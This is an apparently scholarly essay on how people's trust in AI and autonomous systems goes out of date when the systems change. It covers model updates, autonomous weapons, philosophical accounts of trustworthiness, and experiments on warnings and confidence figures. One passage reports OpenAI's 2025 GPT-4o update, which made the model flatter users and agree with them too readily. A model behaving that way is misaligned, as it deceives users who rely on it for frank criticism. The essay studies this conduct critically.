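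*What Lies Beneath?* examined updates to software that uses face recognition to help identify people in historical photographs. In an online experiment and a diary study of real use, people had difficulty noticing updates to the underlying model, even though the updates affected how they worked and how well they did. Users came up with different theories about what was happening. A person who does worse after an update she didn't notice may blame the photographs or herself, and then she has no reason to revise her trust in the software.

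Businesses that build products on another company's model face the same problem. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) discuss a newspaper that uses an image-recognition service on its archive. An update could improve the service overall but make it worse on historic photographs, which make up most of the archive. An overall score would not show that decline. Eyuboglu et al. also note that earlier comparisons of such services before and after an update covered only simple tasks and measured overall performance.

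A well-known model can change in ways that users have no reason to expect from its record. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that its usual tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change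 to be subtle.

GPT-4o's earlier record remained a better guide to some uses than to others. Someone who had found it good at translating letters probably still had useful evidence about its translations, but someone who had relied on it for frank criticism of her business plans no longer had useful evidence about its criticism. She would also have struggled to notice the change, because praise for a weak plan looks like a success until the plan fails. In the models of trust that add up successes and failures, each flattering answer would have counted in the system's favour.

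The users who tried the new version early had the same difficulty. Their approval showed that they liked its answers, so it was a poor way to detect the fault of giving people answers they like. Comparing the versions side by side would have helped only if the comparison had included cases where a good answer was unwelcome.

A user who has saved her earlier work can look for such changes herself. Suppose the doctor keeps 100 old cases with known diagnoses, and the old version was right about 80 of them. If she can run the new version on the same cases before relying on it for patients, she can count how many of the 80 it still gets right and look for a pattern in the rest. The result would be rough, because with 80 cases and a true compatibility of 87.5%, chance alone would typically move her figure by nearly 4 percentage points. But she would still have a list of new mistakes to study.

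She can do this only if she knows that a new version has arrived, and she can postpone the change only if the company still offers the old one. Neither is certain with AI models that run on a company's servers.

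## Trusting a system because one understands why it acts

A doctor who reruns her old cases on each new version of a diagnostic aid replaces an outdated track record with a current one. But people often trust each other without a relevant track record. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017), the philosopher and psychologist David Danks gives the example of his wife, who trusts him to drive safely. She may not know exactly how he will drive, but she knows how he reasons at the wheel.

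He trusts his computer, by contrast, because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, and he stops trusting it when it surprises him. This is reliability-based trust, while his wife's is understanding-based trust, which rests on knowing why someone acts. A person can have both kinds at once.

Understanding why a machine acts would be very useful to people whose machines change, if that understanding stayed valid when the machine's record of reliability did not. Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that soldiers need understanding-based trust in autonomous weapons, and that armed forces gave them no way to develop it.

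### The argument about autonomous weapons

These weapons find, select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. They also respond to changes around them and plan beyond the immediate goal. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides on the same subject, Roff and Danks place such weapons in the near future.

Together with Danks's essay, their argument runs as follows:

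1. Reliability-based trust requires a soldier to know what a weapon will do.
2. A weapon worth calling autonomous acts in new ways, and war keeps putting it in new conditions, so she cannot know this.
3. She therefore needs to understand why it acts, through its values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. People usually work out why others act by assuming that others think as they do, and machines do not think as people do.
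5. The ways in which armed forces buy weapons, train with them and deploy them do not supply this understanding either.
6. Soldiers therefore have no route to the trust they need.

Roff and Danks support the need for understanding by comparing how soldiers trust equipment with how they trust comrades. A rifle only has to be predictable and reliable, and if it jams, the reason is mechanical. Comrades have to trust each other in situations that no training covered, so each needs some idea of the other's reasons. An autonomous weapon fits neither case because, unlike a rifle, it can do something new even in familiar conditions, and unlike a comrade, it has no human beliefs or desires. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that greater autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

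In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that to judge whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation, a user has to know what it prioritises and which actions are open to it.

A made-up example shows how this could work. A driverless army truck carries supplies through a town and takes the route with the lowest cost, which it calculates like this:

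cost = minutes + w × pedestrians passed at close range

Here w is the most extra minutes the truck will drive to avoid passing one pedestrian. If w is 2, a 10-minute route past eight pedestrians counts as 26 minutes, so the truck takes a 20-minute route past nobody instead. A soldier who knows w and can see the streets can predict this even in a town where the truck has never been. Having watched the truck make a thousand deliveries on empty roads would not be enough to predict it.

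### Predicting success without predicting moves

Danks gives an example of a useful surprise from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In 2016 it won the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that Danks says "no human player would ever make". He argues that such surprises make it hard to base trust on predictability.

But a spectator could have confidently bet on AlphaGo and still been as surprised by the move as everyone else. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses this puzzle using the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict Kasparov's moves, and in any position he would make the same guess for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because he can use it to predict who is likely to win.

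One reader, in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, added that predicting the result of Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win, whereas the probabilities of each bounce in a pinball machine are enough to show that the ball will reach the bottom. In principle, the probability of every move in every possible chess position would also be enough to predict the result. Nobody could write out such a list, though, and knowing the goal is a much shorter way to the same prediction. Someone who knew nothing about chess could also make it by looking up Kasparov's past results.

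Roff and Danks's argument combines two kinds of novelty, new behavior and new conditions, which affect trust differently. AlphaGo behaves in new ways under familiar conditions. The positions change from game to game, but the rules and what counts as winning do not, so its past wins remain good evidence that it will win again. A weapon that surprised soldiers only with clever tactics could still earn trust based on reliability in the same way. New conditions damage trust more, because they can disrupt the stable process that makes a record informative.

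Success is also a narrower idea in Go than in war. No legal move in Go hurts anyone, whereas a weapon could reach its objective in a way that kills civilians. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that the laws of war require an attack to be directed at a specific military objective, and it is hard to see how anyone could direct a very unpredictable weapon in that way. A soldier must therefore be able to predict that the weapon will not do certain things, even if she cannot predict exactly what it will do. She could record every unlawful attack as a failure, but such failures should be rare as well as serious, and a clean record is least informative about failures of that kind.

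### Degrees of autonomy

The argument concerns weapons "worth calling autonomous", and people can disagree about how many weapons that includes. Danks himself prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities rather than autonomous systems. A weapon that perceives a target and takes a simple action differs from one that can plan. Payne, in an article for the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*, describes autonomy as a continuum with two dimensions: how specific the target is and how flexibly the weapon can carry out the attack.

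Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, also holds that systems often fall between fully automated and fully autonomous. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she points out that some autonomous weapons already reliably hit fixed, well-mapped targets that people have selected. By her account, these weapons fail only when people make mistakes, such as entering the wrong target information.

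Reliability-based trust seems adequate for weapons like these. Roff and Danks can agree, since their definition excludes them, but their conclusion then covers fewer cases than it first appears to. It may also apply to only part of a weapon. For example, a soldier could trust a drone's navigation because of its record and need to understand only how the drone chooses targets.

Commanders can also restrict where a weapon operates. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that even self-learning weapons may be morally acceptable to use, despite their unpredictability, if the conditions of use are restricted. For example, a weapon that operates for one hour over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships has fewer ways to do unexpected harm.

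The restriction protects people only while the conditions hold, and the weapon may not detect that they have changed. Danks says that AI developers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. He wants a person to examine the system and its surroundings and decide whether it should start its mission. That suits a missile that flies for two minutes better than a loitering weapon, which can stay in an area for a long time without supervision, so a fishing boat may arrive after the person has decided.

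### Does the soldier need to understand it herself?

Most people who take a medicine do not know how it works and rely on a regulator that has tested it. Cummings proposes something similar for weapons, which she calls "meaningful human certification". Many critics of autonomous weapons demand meaningful human control instead, but she considers that control an illusion in much of modern combat because operators have too little time and too much information to make good decisions about life and death. She would have people exercise their judgement beforehand, when they test and approve the weapon.

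One of Danks's own examples seems to support her. Danks lists patients' trust in their surgeons as a case of trust between people that depends on understanding. Yet many patients meet their surgeon once, for a few minutes, and know little about his values. They rely on his licence and on the hospital that employs him. Soldiers likewise often have to trust a replacement who arrived that morning, and they do so partly because the same army trained them all.

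Certification does not solve the problem of new conditions, however, because testers, like soldiers, cannot put a weapon through every situation in advance. Cummings accepts that autonomous weapons for dynamic environments were not ready in 2019, and those are the weapons that concern Roff and Danks. But testers have time, simulators and access to the developers, so they are better placed than soldiers to find out why a weapon acts as it does. If they succeed, a soldier can rely on their understanding. She is then mainly trusting the testers, whose motives she can judge as she judges anyone else's.

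A person deploying an autonomous weapon may still want more than a certificate. Danks says that in Western armed forces, that person is responsible if the weapon goes wrong, which gives a military a strong reason not to use it unless people really trust it.

Much defence research requires less understanding for trust than Roff and Danks do. *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes trust as essentially a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says trust exists when people have certain expectations of an AI's behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. But RUSI does not think good performance is enough to create trust, and says military organisation, culture and leadership would also have to change.

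Soldiers care about more than performance. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an experiment in which US service members' willingness to work with AI-enhanced weapons depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Liptak's *Fighting in the loop* cites a survey of about 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, most of whom would not want to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons.

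*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on trust in AI, reports that people strongly distrust the use of autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral than humans. These findings do not show that people would trust the weapons if they understood them better. They might understand a weapon and still object to it, and learning more about how it selects its targets could make them distrust it more.

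### Reading a machine's motives

People constantly infer each other's beliefs and desires, usually without noticing. Danks explains that they can do this because humans reason in roughly the same way, though from different beliefs, desires and experiences. Such inferences fail with machines that reason differently, and much of the progress in machine learning came from letting machines do so.

His example is a ball that rolls into the road. Most drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. Passengers in a driverless car expect it to recognise the ball and get ready to stop, but the car may detect only an obstacle and swerve round it at full speed. If those passengers had watched the car avoid obstacles smoothly for a month, they might well have concluded that it was a careful driver.

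Danks says that if someone puts a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, many driverless cars' perception systems will classify it as a speed-limit sign. A human driver would hardly make that mistake, so a passenger who imagines herself in the car's place will not expect it. On a battlefield, an enemy would look for such mistakes.

These examples show that people cannot understand a machine by treating it as a person, but they can understand it in other ways. Danks says only that passengers cannot develop interpersonal trust in a car "simply by watching it drive". An engineer could tell them that the car treats a ball like any other obstacle, and they would then know why it swerves and when to brake for themselves. This explanation belongs to what Lee and See call process, and people can follow it without imagining that the car has a mind, just as vets learn what frightens a horse without assuming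 that it thinks as they do.

The difficulty is therefore smaller than the fourth step of the argument suggests, but it remains, because people have to study a machine to understand it, while they understand each other quickly and without effort. A soldier under fire has no time to recall an engineer's briefing and may go back to treating the weapon as a comrade.

Danks considers whether manufacturers could instead give cars a more human-like psychology, so that passengers could interpret their behavior correctly. In 2017 he thought this would require a massive change in the direction of research. Since then, developers have trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and these models often respond much as a person would. A car with such a model might well slow down for the ball. Its passengers would then have better grounds for interpreting its behavior as they interpret people's,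 but they could also be more badly mistaken when it didn't behave like a person.

### A handler, joint training and a new way of buying weapons

Roff and Danks suggest three changes that could give soldiers the understanding they lack, and think armed forces might need all three. The proposals still need testing.

The first is a specialist handler, like the soldiers who work with military dogs. A handler spends months with one animal, learns to read it and advises the rest of the unit, whose members then need to trust only the handler, which saves a great deal of training. *The Robot Dogs of War* also compares autonomous weapons with working dogs, and concludes that several common ethical objections to the weapons are overstated or depend on circumstances. This ethical conclusion does not settle whether a handler could come to know a weapon as well as a dog.

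A handler may find a weapon harder to understand than a dog. Dogs and people are both mammals that get tired and frightened, so a handler can read a dog at least partly the way people read each other. A dog's character also changes slowly and in front of its handler, whereas a software update could change a weapon overnight. The handler would then have the most to unlearn, like the experienced doctor whose diagnostic aid received an incompatible update. A unit that lost its handler in combat would also lose most of its understanding of the weapon.

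In joint training, the whole unit would work with the weapon from boot camp onwards or take it on low-stakes missions. This would give more people direct experience of the weapon, but mostly of what it does rather than why. By Roff and Danks's reasoning, training cannot cover every situation that soldiers will meet. If Danks is right about watching a car drive, long exercises could leave a unit confident but mistaken about why the weapon acts as it does.

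How quickly people can learn a system's priorities depends heavily on the exercises they choose. Suppose the soldiers who work with the supply truck know only that w lies between 0 and 8. They could test it with a detour that costs four extra minutes for each pedestrian it avoids. If the truck takes the detour, w is above 4, and if not, it is below. Each trial set at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so five trials would narrow it to a quarter of a minute. A hundred ordinary deliveries might not narrow it at all if every detour was either very short or very long. Real systems weigh many things at once, and not always consistently, so they would need far more trials.

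Lyons, Clark and colleagues, in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, recommend scenario-based training together with information about a system's goals, the limits of its tasks and the analysis behind its actions. This partly answers the objection to joint training, because soldiers would not have to infer why the weapon acts from its behaviour alone.

The third change is a new process for developing and acquiring weapons, so that everyone involved understands what a weapon is and what it is for. Lyons and colleagues similarly call for designers, testers and users to share an understanding of the system's intent. This change goes furthest, since it could lead designers to build weapons that soldiers find easier to understand. It is also likely to be the slowest, because weapons can take many years to develop and soldiers who helped to specify one may have left the army by the time it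 arrives.

Roff later warned in an interview with the Carnegie Council that an organisation might not use even the best autonomous system as its designers intended if the organisation's culture and training have not prepared people for it.

British policy has moved some way in this direction. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card the Centre for Military Ethics made with the UK's defence laboratory, describes a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024. The directive requires that staff understand how their AI systems behave and where their limits lie, that systems be designed so operators can interpret them, and that they be assessed throughout their lives. The last requirement matters most for systems that change, because without it, what people learn from a handler, a training course or an acquisition process may apply only to the version that existed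 at the time.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers would reject the whole discussion, because they think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guiding idea of those guidelines "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning in three steps:

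1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or respects moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. AI systems therefore cannot be trustworthy.

The first step of the argument draws on Annette Baier's influential 1986 account, in which trusting someone means relying on that person's goodwill. Ryan and Hatherley, among others, have made versions of this argument. They claim that the words "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" do not apply to AI systems, just as colour words do not apply to numbers.

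Other philosophers avoid this conclusion by defining trust without motives. Ferrario, who later wrote *Update Opacity* with Hatherley, took this view with two colleagues in 2020 and 2021. On their account, a doctor at first relies on a medical AI while still revising her beliefs about how well it performs, and she trusts it once she relies on it without checking. Trust of this kind is especially fragile when a system changes, because a doctor who has stopped checking will be slow to notice an update.

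Zanotti and colleagues find both positions unsatisfactory. If trust requires goodwill, nobody can use the idea of trustworthy AI. If trust is only unmonitored reliance, the idea adds little to reliability and leaves out values such as fairness and respect for human autonomy. An algorithm for detecting skin cancer could perform very well in tests and still be unfair because its developers used too few pictures of dark skin.

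They solve this by treating trust in people and trust in AI as two different concepts with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both give a vulnerable person some assurance when the outcome is uncertain. With people, the additional requirement may be goodwill or a sense of obligation. Someone climbing a rickety ladder, for example, can take some comfort from the fact that the colleague holding it has a duty not to let go on purpose. With AI, the additional requirement consists of features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. AI systems can have these features without having motives, so the three-step argument does not apply to the concept of trust in AI.

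Critics could object that this stretches the word "trust" to cover something else. Zanotti and colleagues answer that they are separating two concepts, not enlarging one, and that the common core justifies using the same word for both. They also consider the worry that talk of trusting machines takes responsibility away from people. They think the usual alternative, speaking only of reliance and building ethical values into it, carries the same risk because it encourages people to treat ethics as a technical matter for designers.

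Their reply shows that "trustworthy AI" can have a coherent meaning. It is less clear that the extra features give the kind of assurance that Jessie's duty does. Unequal accuracy across skin tones is itself a matter of reliability, measured separately for each group of patients. Oversight adds something beyond reliability, but that addition comes from the people who oversee the system. When an update changes the system, earlier evidence of its fairness may go out of date along with the rest of its record.

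The dispute also matters less to Roff and Danks than it might seem. They agree that autonomous weapons are not moral agents, but their understanding-based trust requires only that the soldier know the weapon's dispositions and find them suitable, so the weapon does not need goodwill. Knowledge alone would not be enough, since she may understand an enemy sniper's reasons without trusting him. If trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach her goals, as it is for Lee and See, a machine with well-understood and suitable dispositions can deserve it without caring about anyone.

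People treat AI as something they can trust. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", and thought that an AI could have good intentions. People who think this way may trust a system because they believe they understand its motives, when it has none of the kind they imagine.

### When understanding goes out of date

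If a track record can become outdated, so might an understanding of why a system acts. Roff and Danks's distinction between planning autonomy and learning autonomy helps show when this could happen. A system with planning autonomy works out new actions for itself but can keep the same priorities, while a system that learns may change them.

The supply truck has planning autonomy as long as w stays at 2. It may take a route nobody has seen before, but a soldier who knows how it weighs time against pedestrians can still understand the choice. Suppose the truck also learns from its deliveries, and w gradually falls from 2 to 1. The table shows its choices before and after this change, with the costs of the shorter and longer routes in brackets.

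| Shorter route | Longer route | Choice when w = 2 | Choice when w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 1 pedestrian | 15 minutes, none | Shorter (12 against 15) | Shorter (11 against 15) |
| 10 minutes, 8 pedestrians | 12 minutes, none | Longer (26 against 12) | Longer (18 against 12) |
| 10 minutes, 8 pedestrians | 20 minutes, none | Longer (26 against 20) | Shorter (18 against 20) |

The truck's behaviour changes only when a detour adds between one and two minutes for each pedestrian it avoids. If no such choice has come up since w fell, the soldiers have seen nothing unusual. They still believe that the truck will go round a crowded market, and they can correctly explain why it used to.

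Understanding and track records can therefore go out of date separately. If an update gave the truck a better map without changing w, its old delivery times would not predict the new ones well, but the soldiers would still understand its priorities. If learning lowered w, the soldiers would be wrong about its priorities, while its delivery record would look as good as before, or better, because the truck would arrive sooner.

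People's dispositions also change, but an adult's values seldom change overnight. Those who live or serve with someone often notice signs of a change before it matters, though old friends sometimes misjudge each other. When a manufacturer updates a weapon, every copy can change at once, with no outward sign. Danks's wife can expect him to drive tomorrow much as he does today, but a soldier needs a further reason to expect the same of her truck.

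She could repeat the five trials after every update or at regular intervals. This takes much less work than collecting a new record of deliveries, because each trial tests the priority directly. It works only if she already knows which priorities to test. A truck that had acquired a new priority, such as staying close to other vehicles, could pass all five.

It would also help her to know what the truck learns from. If its developers reward it only for fast deliveries, she can expect w to fall even if she has seen no sign of it yet. This knowledge lasts longer than knowledge of w itself because it remains correct while w changes. Similarly, someone who knew how OpenAI had used people's ratings to train GPT-4o had reason to expect more flattery, though she could hardly have predicted how much more.

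## Signals that help people adjust their trust

A soldier can test her truck's priorities after an update only if she has time, a safe place and some idea of what to test. Most users of changing machines have none of these. Researchers have therefore tried to build machines that give signals during use to prompt people to revise their trust. Unlike a one-time update notice, these signals might help even with a change that nobody announced. However, they all depend on some measure of the machine's reliability, and a change may make that measure wrong too.

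### Warnings that follow a poor choice

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose warning people only when their choices suggest that they trust a machine too much or too little. Their method compares three probabilities:

- P_auto: the probability that the machine will do the task successfully;
- P_man: the probability that the person will do it successfully by hand;
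- P_trust: the person's own estimate of P_auto.

Nobody can observe P_trust directly, so the method looks for cases where poor calibration leads to the wrong choice:

over-trust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto

The person's choice shows the first half of each condition. If she leaves the task to the machine, she presumably thinks it will do better than she would. The designers have to estimate the second half. A warning appears when her current choice and at least one of the two before it look wrong, so a single odd choice doesn't trigger one.

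This definition of over-trust is narrower than the usual one. Suppose a doctor believes her diagnostic aid is right 95% of the time, but an update has lowered its accuracy to 85%. Alone, she would be right 75% of the time. By the usual definition she now over-trusts the aid, but she gets no warning because she still does better by following it.

In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they either let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspected the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its reliability fell to 50%. Participants' own inspections were right at least 80% of the time both before and during the storm. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability, but participants never learned which inspections were correct.

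The analysis covered 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time. Without warnings, the share of manual inspections rose from 15% in good weather to 22% in the storm, which was not a statistically significant change. Among people who saw a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea", it rose from 17% to 63%. A red triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with eyes all had smaller effects. In the storm, people who got the written warning inspected 72% of checkpoints correctly, compared with 60% for those who got no warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The group with the written warning was significantly better at telling potholes from intact road.

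*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020) reports a second experiment, in which Okamura and Yamada both raised and lowered the drone's reliability. Seventy people inspected three blocks of eight checkpoints. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. The table shows how often people inspected by hand.

| Weather in the three blocks | Written warnings | First block | Second block | Third block |
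|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The warnings clearly helped people who had started in good weather and then over-trusted the drone in the storm. The evidence that they reduced under-trust is weaker. When the weather improved, manual inspections fell by 23 points with warnings and by 14 points without. Only the fall with warnings was statistically significant, but the groups had only 14 and 21 people, and the study did not test whether the two falls differed. People who had started in a storm also took over more often in the second storm without a warning.

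The indicator alone had surprisingly little effect on people who started in good weather. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people need new evidence to change their minds but won't get it until they change what they do, and that a warning breaks this circle. But people may simply have obeyed the warning. Neither experiment measured trust separately from choices, so a participant could have followed the warning without trusting the drone any less. She would then have been relying on the warning system, which could also be wrong.

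The warnings in the experiments were based on correct information because the researchers controlled the drone's reliability. For real systems, they suggest calculating P_auto from the machine's sensors and algorithms, and estimating P_man from the conditions of the task or from practice runs. An update could make the calculated P_auto wrong. Suppose it lowers the drone's reliability to 50%, but the warning software still uses 88%. People who keep relying on the drone would get no warning, while people who noticed its mistakes and rightly started to inspect by hand would be told that this might not be a good idea.

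Warnings can mislead some people even without an update. In good weather, the drone was right 88% of the time and people working by hand averaged 83% in a preliminary test. A person who was right 93% of the time by hand would get under-trust warnings for working by hand, even though that was the better choice.

### Confidence shown with each answer

A machine can also show a confidence level with each answer, so that a person can accept some answers and check others. These levels are accurate if, for example, answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Engineers also call this calibration, but here the word refers to the machine's figures rather than the person's trust.

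Showing people a model's confidence in its predictions does not always help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's performance but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with the model. In another experiment, the confidence shown with each prediction had little effect on trust, while the model's overall accuracy had a larger effect.

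If the figures are inaccurate, people may be able to learn what they really mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people online. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. She judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour, so only the confidence could help her. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns:

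| Confidence pattern | When the AI was probably right | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to read the overconfident and underconfident figures as well as the standard ones. The reversed figures were much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. By that measure, 44% of the group shown reversed figures were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% of each of the other groups.

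To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers modelled how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate, v, of the probability that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her baseline trust and w is her sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each trial, the model compares v with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. It then changes b by α(g − v) and w by α(g − v) · log(c / (1 − c)). The learning rate α can differ between b and w, and between right and wrong answers. An answer marked 50% leaves w unchanged because log(c / (1 − c)) is zero.

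At the start, the average participant treated an answer marked 50% as about 65% likely to be right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, which means the average participant now treated the same answer as 13% likely to be right. When the AI's confidence was reversed, the people who learned ended with a clearly negative w. The non-learners' w ended near zero, which suggests that they had stopped using the confidence figures but had not learned that the figures were reversed.

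When an update changes the meaning of an AI's confidence figure, what a person has learned about that figure can go out of date. The effect of such a change can be calculated from the settings Li and Steyvers published for their simulated AIs. Suppose a user has learned to believe the standard AI whenever its confidence is above 50%, and so correctly judges whether its answers are right about 97% of the time. An update then makes the AI overconfident, so that nearly all its right answers and about half its wrong ones have a confidence above 50%. If she keeps her rule, she will judge correctly only about 75% of the time.

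The AI is still right half the time, so she cannot detect the change from its success rate. Relearning could also take her longer than it took the participants, who started with only a mild expectation about what the figures meant. The experiment cannot show whether it would, because each participant saw only one pattern.

The experiment also made learning unusually easy. The AI's right and wrong answers had very different confidence levels, and participants learned the correct answer immediately. Doctors who use a diagnostic aid often lack such prompt feedback, and without it they cannot relearn what the aid's confidence means.

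*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which the AI's confidence became misleading during use. People bet up to 10 cents on whether each of the AI's answers was right. One group saw ten answers with informative confidence, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. In the last 20 trials, this group could again tell which answers to believe, judging 90% correctly, compared with 92% in a group that had seen no misleading confidence. But they still bet more cautiously, averaging 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

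Language models are a realistic example, because developers train them further after they have learned to predict text. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which this further training altered models' stated confidence, even when it improved their performance. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the training pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. A new version can therefore be better at a task while its "90% sure" is less reliable than before.

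The effect can also appear where developers might not look for it. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made their confidence much less accurate in languages with little available text, even though the training had not included those languages.

Developers could correct a model's stated confidence figures so that users don't have to relearn what they mean. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* found that models contain fairly accurate internal information about whether they will be right, but that the confidence they express is almost unrelated to it. Using this information to adjust the stated confidence made the figures considerably more accurate. After an update, developers would need to check that the adjustment still worked. *Position* (2026) points out that a model cannot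 calculate its own accuracy without an outside source of correct answers, so someone has to collect new cases with known answers that resemble the cases users bring.

### Comparing trust with trustworthiness during use

A more ambitious approach estimates both the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness while they work together, and steps in when the two differ too much. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this and tested it with 15 people, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The sessions produced 144 recorded steps, enough to show how the system behaves but not how users in general would respond.

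At each step, the system calculates:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

Both estimates ran from 0 to 1. A gap above a threshold counted as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counted as under-trust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. The estimate of human trust started from a questionnaire. After that, about 85% of the weight went to whether people accepted the chatbot's answers and the rest to their ratings, so the estimate measured reliance more than trust.

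The machine's score came from a hidden observer, who planted faults in some answers and judged how serious each one was. The score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while the participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. The system therefore classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had asked any questions. Its standard message for under-trust was that the chatbot generally performs well and that they could rely on it, although nobody had yet tested it on their task.

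Some of the over-trust the system recorded was also misleading. In one legal session, a planted fault lowered the machine's score from 0.730 to 0.492 while the participant's trust was 0.876, so the system recorded a large gap before she had seen the faulty answer. Even when the researchers allowed for this delay, people's estimated trust did not change after 16 of 25 such drops in the machine's score.

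Standard warnings had little effect. When a warning appeared alone during over-trust, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Warnings worked better in the drone experiments, where they appeared immediately after a questionable choice. In CRiDiT, the gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of 144 steps, so people may have grown used to the warnings. The tasks and measures also differed, so the comparison does not show that timing was the reason.

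Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between people's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of over-trust. This does not show that people became more careful, because each correction raised the score by design, and trust rose in three of the six cases. If the chatbot remained unreliable in general, one corrected answer could make a user's excessive trust look well calibrated.

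Ding and colleagues want to replace the observer with automatic monitoring. The system would then have to measure its own reliability on the task, which becomes uncertain after an update. They also propose that the system should not classify a user's trust until it has enough evidence about the type of task. Applying this rule after every update would avoid false reassurance, but users would get no help when they knew least about the new version.

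### Predicting how people will react to a change

Designers could choose better signals if they could predict how people respond when signals change or stop matching a machine's behaviour. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, simulated this with a model of human memory. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. To make a new choice, it blends the outcomes of similar experiences, giving more weight to those with higher activation:

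activation = log(Σ t^(−d)) + noise

The sum covers each time the experience occurred, where t is how long ago that was and d controls how fast memories fade. The researchers set d to 0.5, so an occurrence 100 times as old as another adds a tenth as much to the sum. Old results lose weight, unlike in the Beta model, but so slowly that many of them can still outweigh a few recent ones after a machine changes.

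The simulated task was to find a target in an aerial image. An automated aid pointed towards it at once but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The screen showed the age of the aid's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The two cues together perfectly predicted when the aid would fail. The model's estimates of the aid's reliability (77–81%) were close to the ratings of 16 people who had done the task (74–82%).

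Lebiere and colleagues then made the aid sometimes fail when the cues indicated it would succeed, which lowered its overall reliability to about 63%. When these failures were spread randomly over the session, simulated users who saw both cues chose the commander 27% of the time, up from 19%. When the same number of failures fell in the first third, they chose the commander 34% of the time. Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones, so the early failures had a larger effect because they came before users had built up trust.

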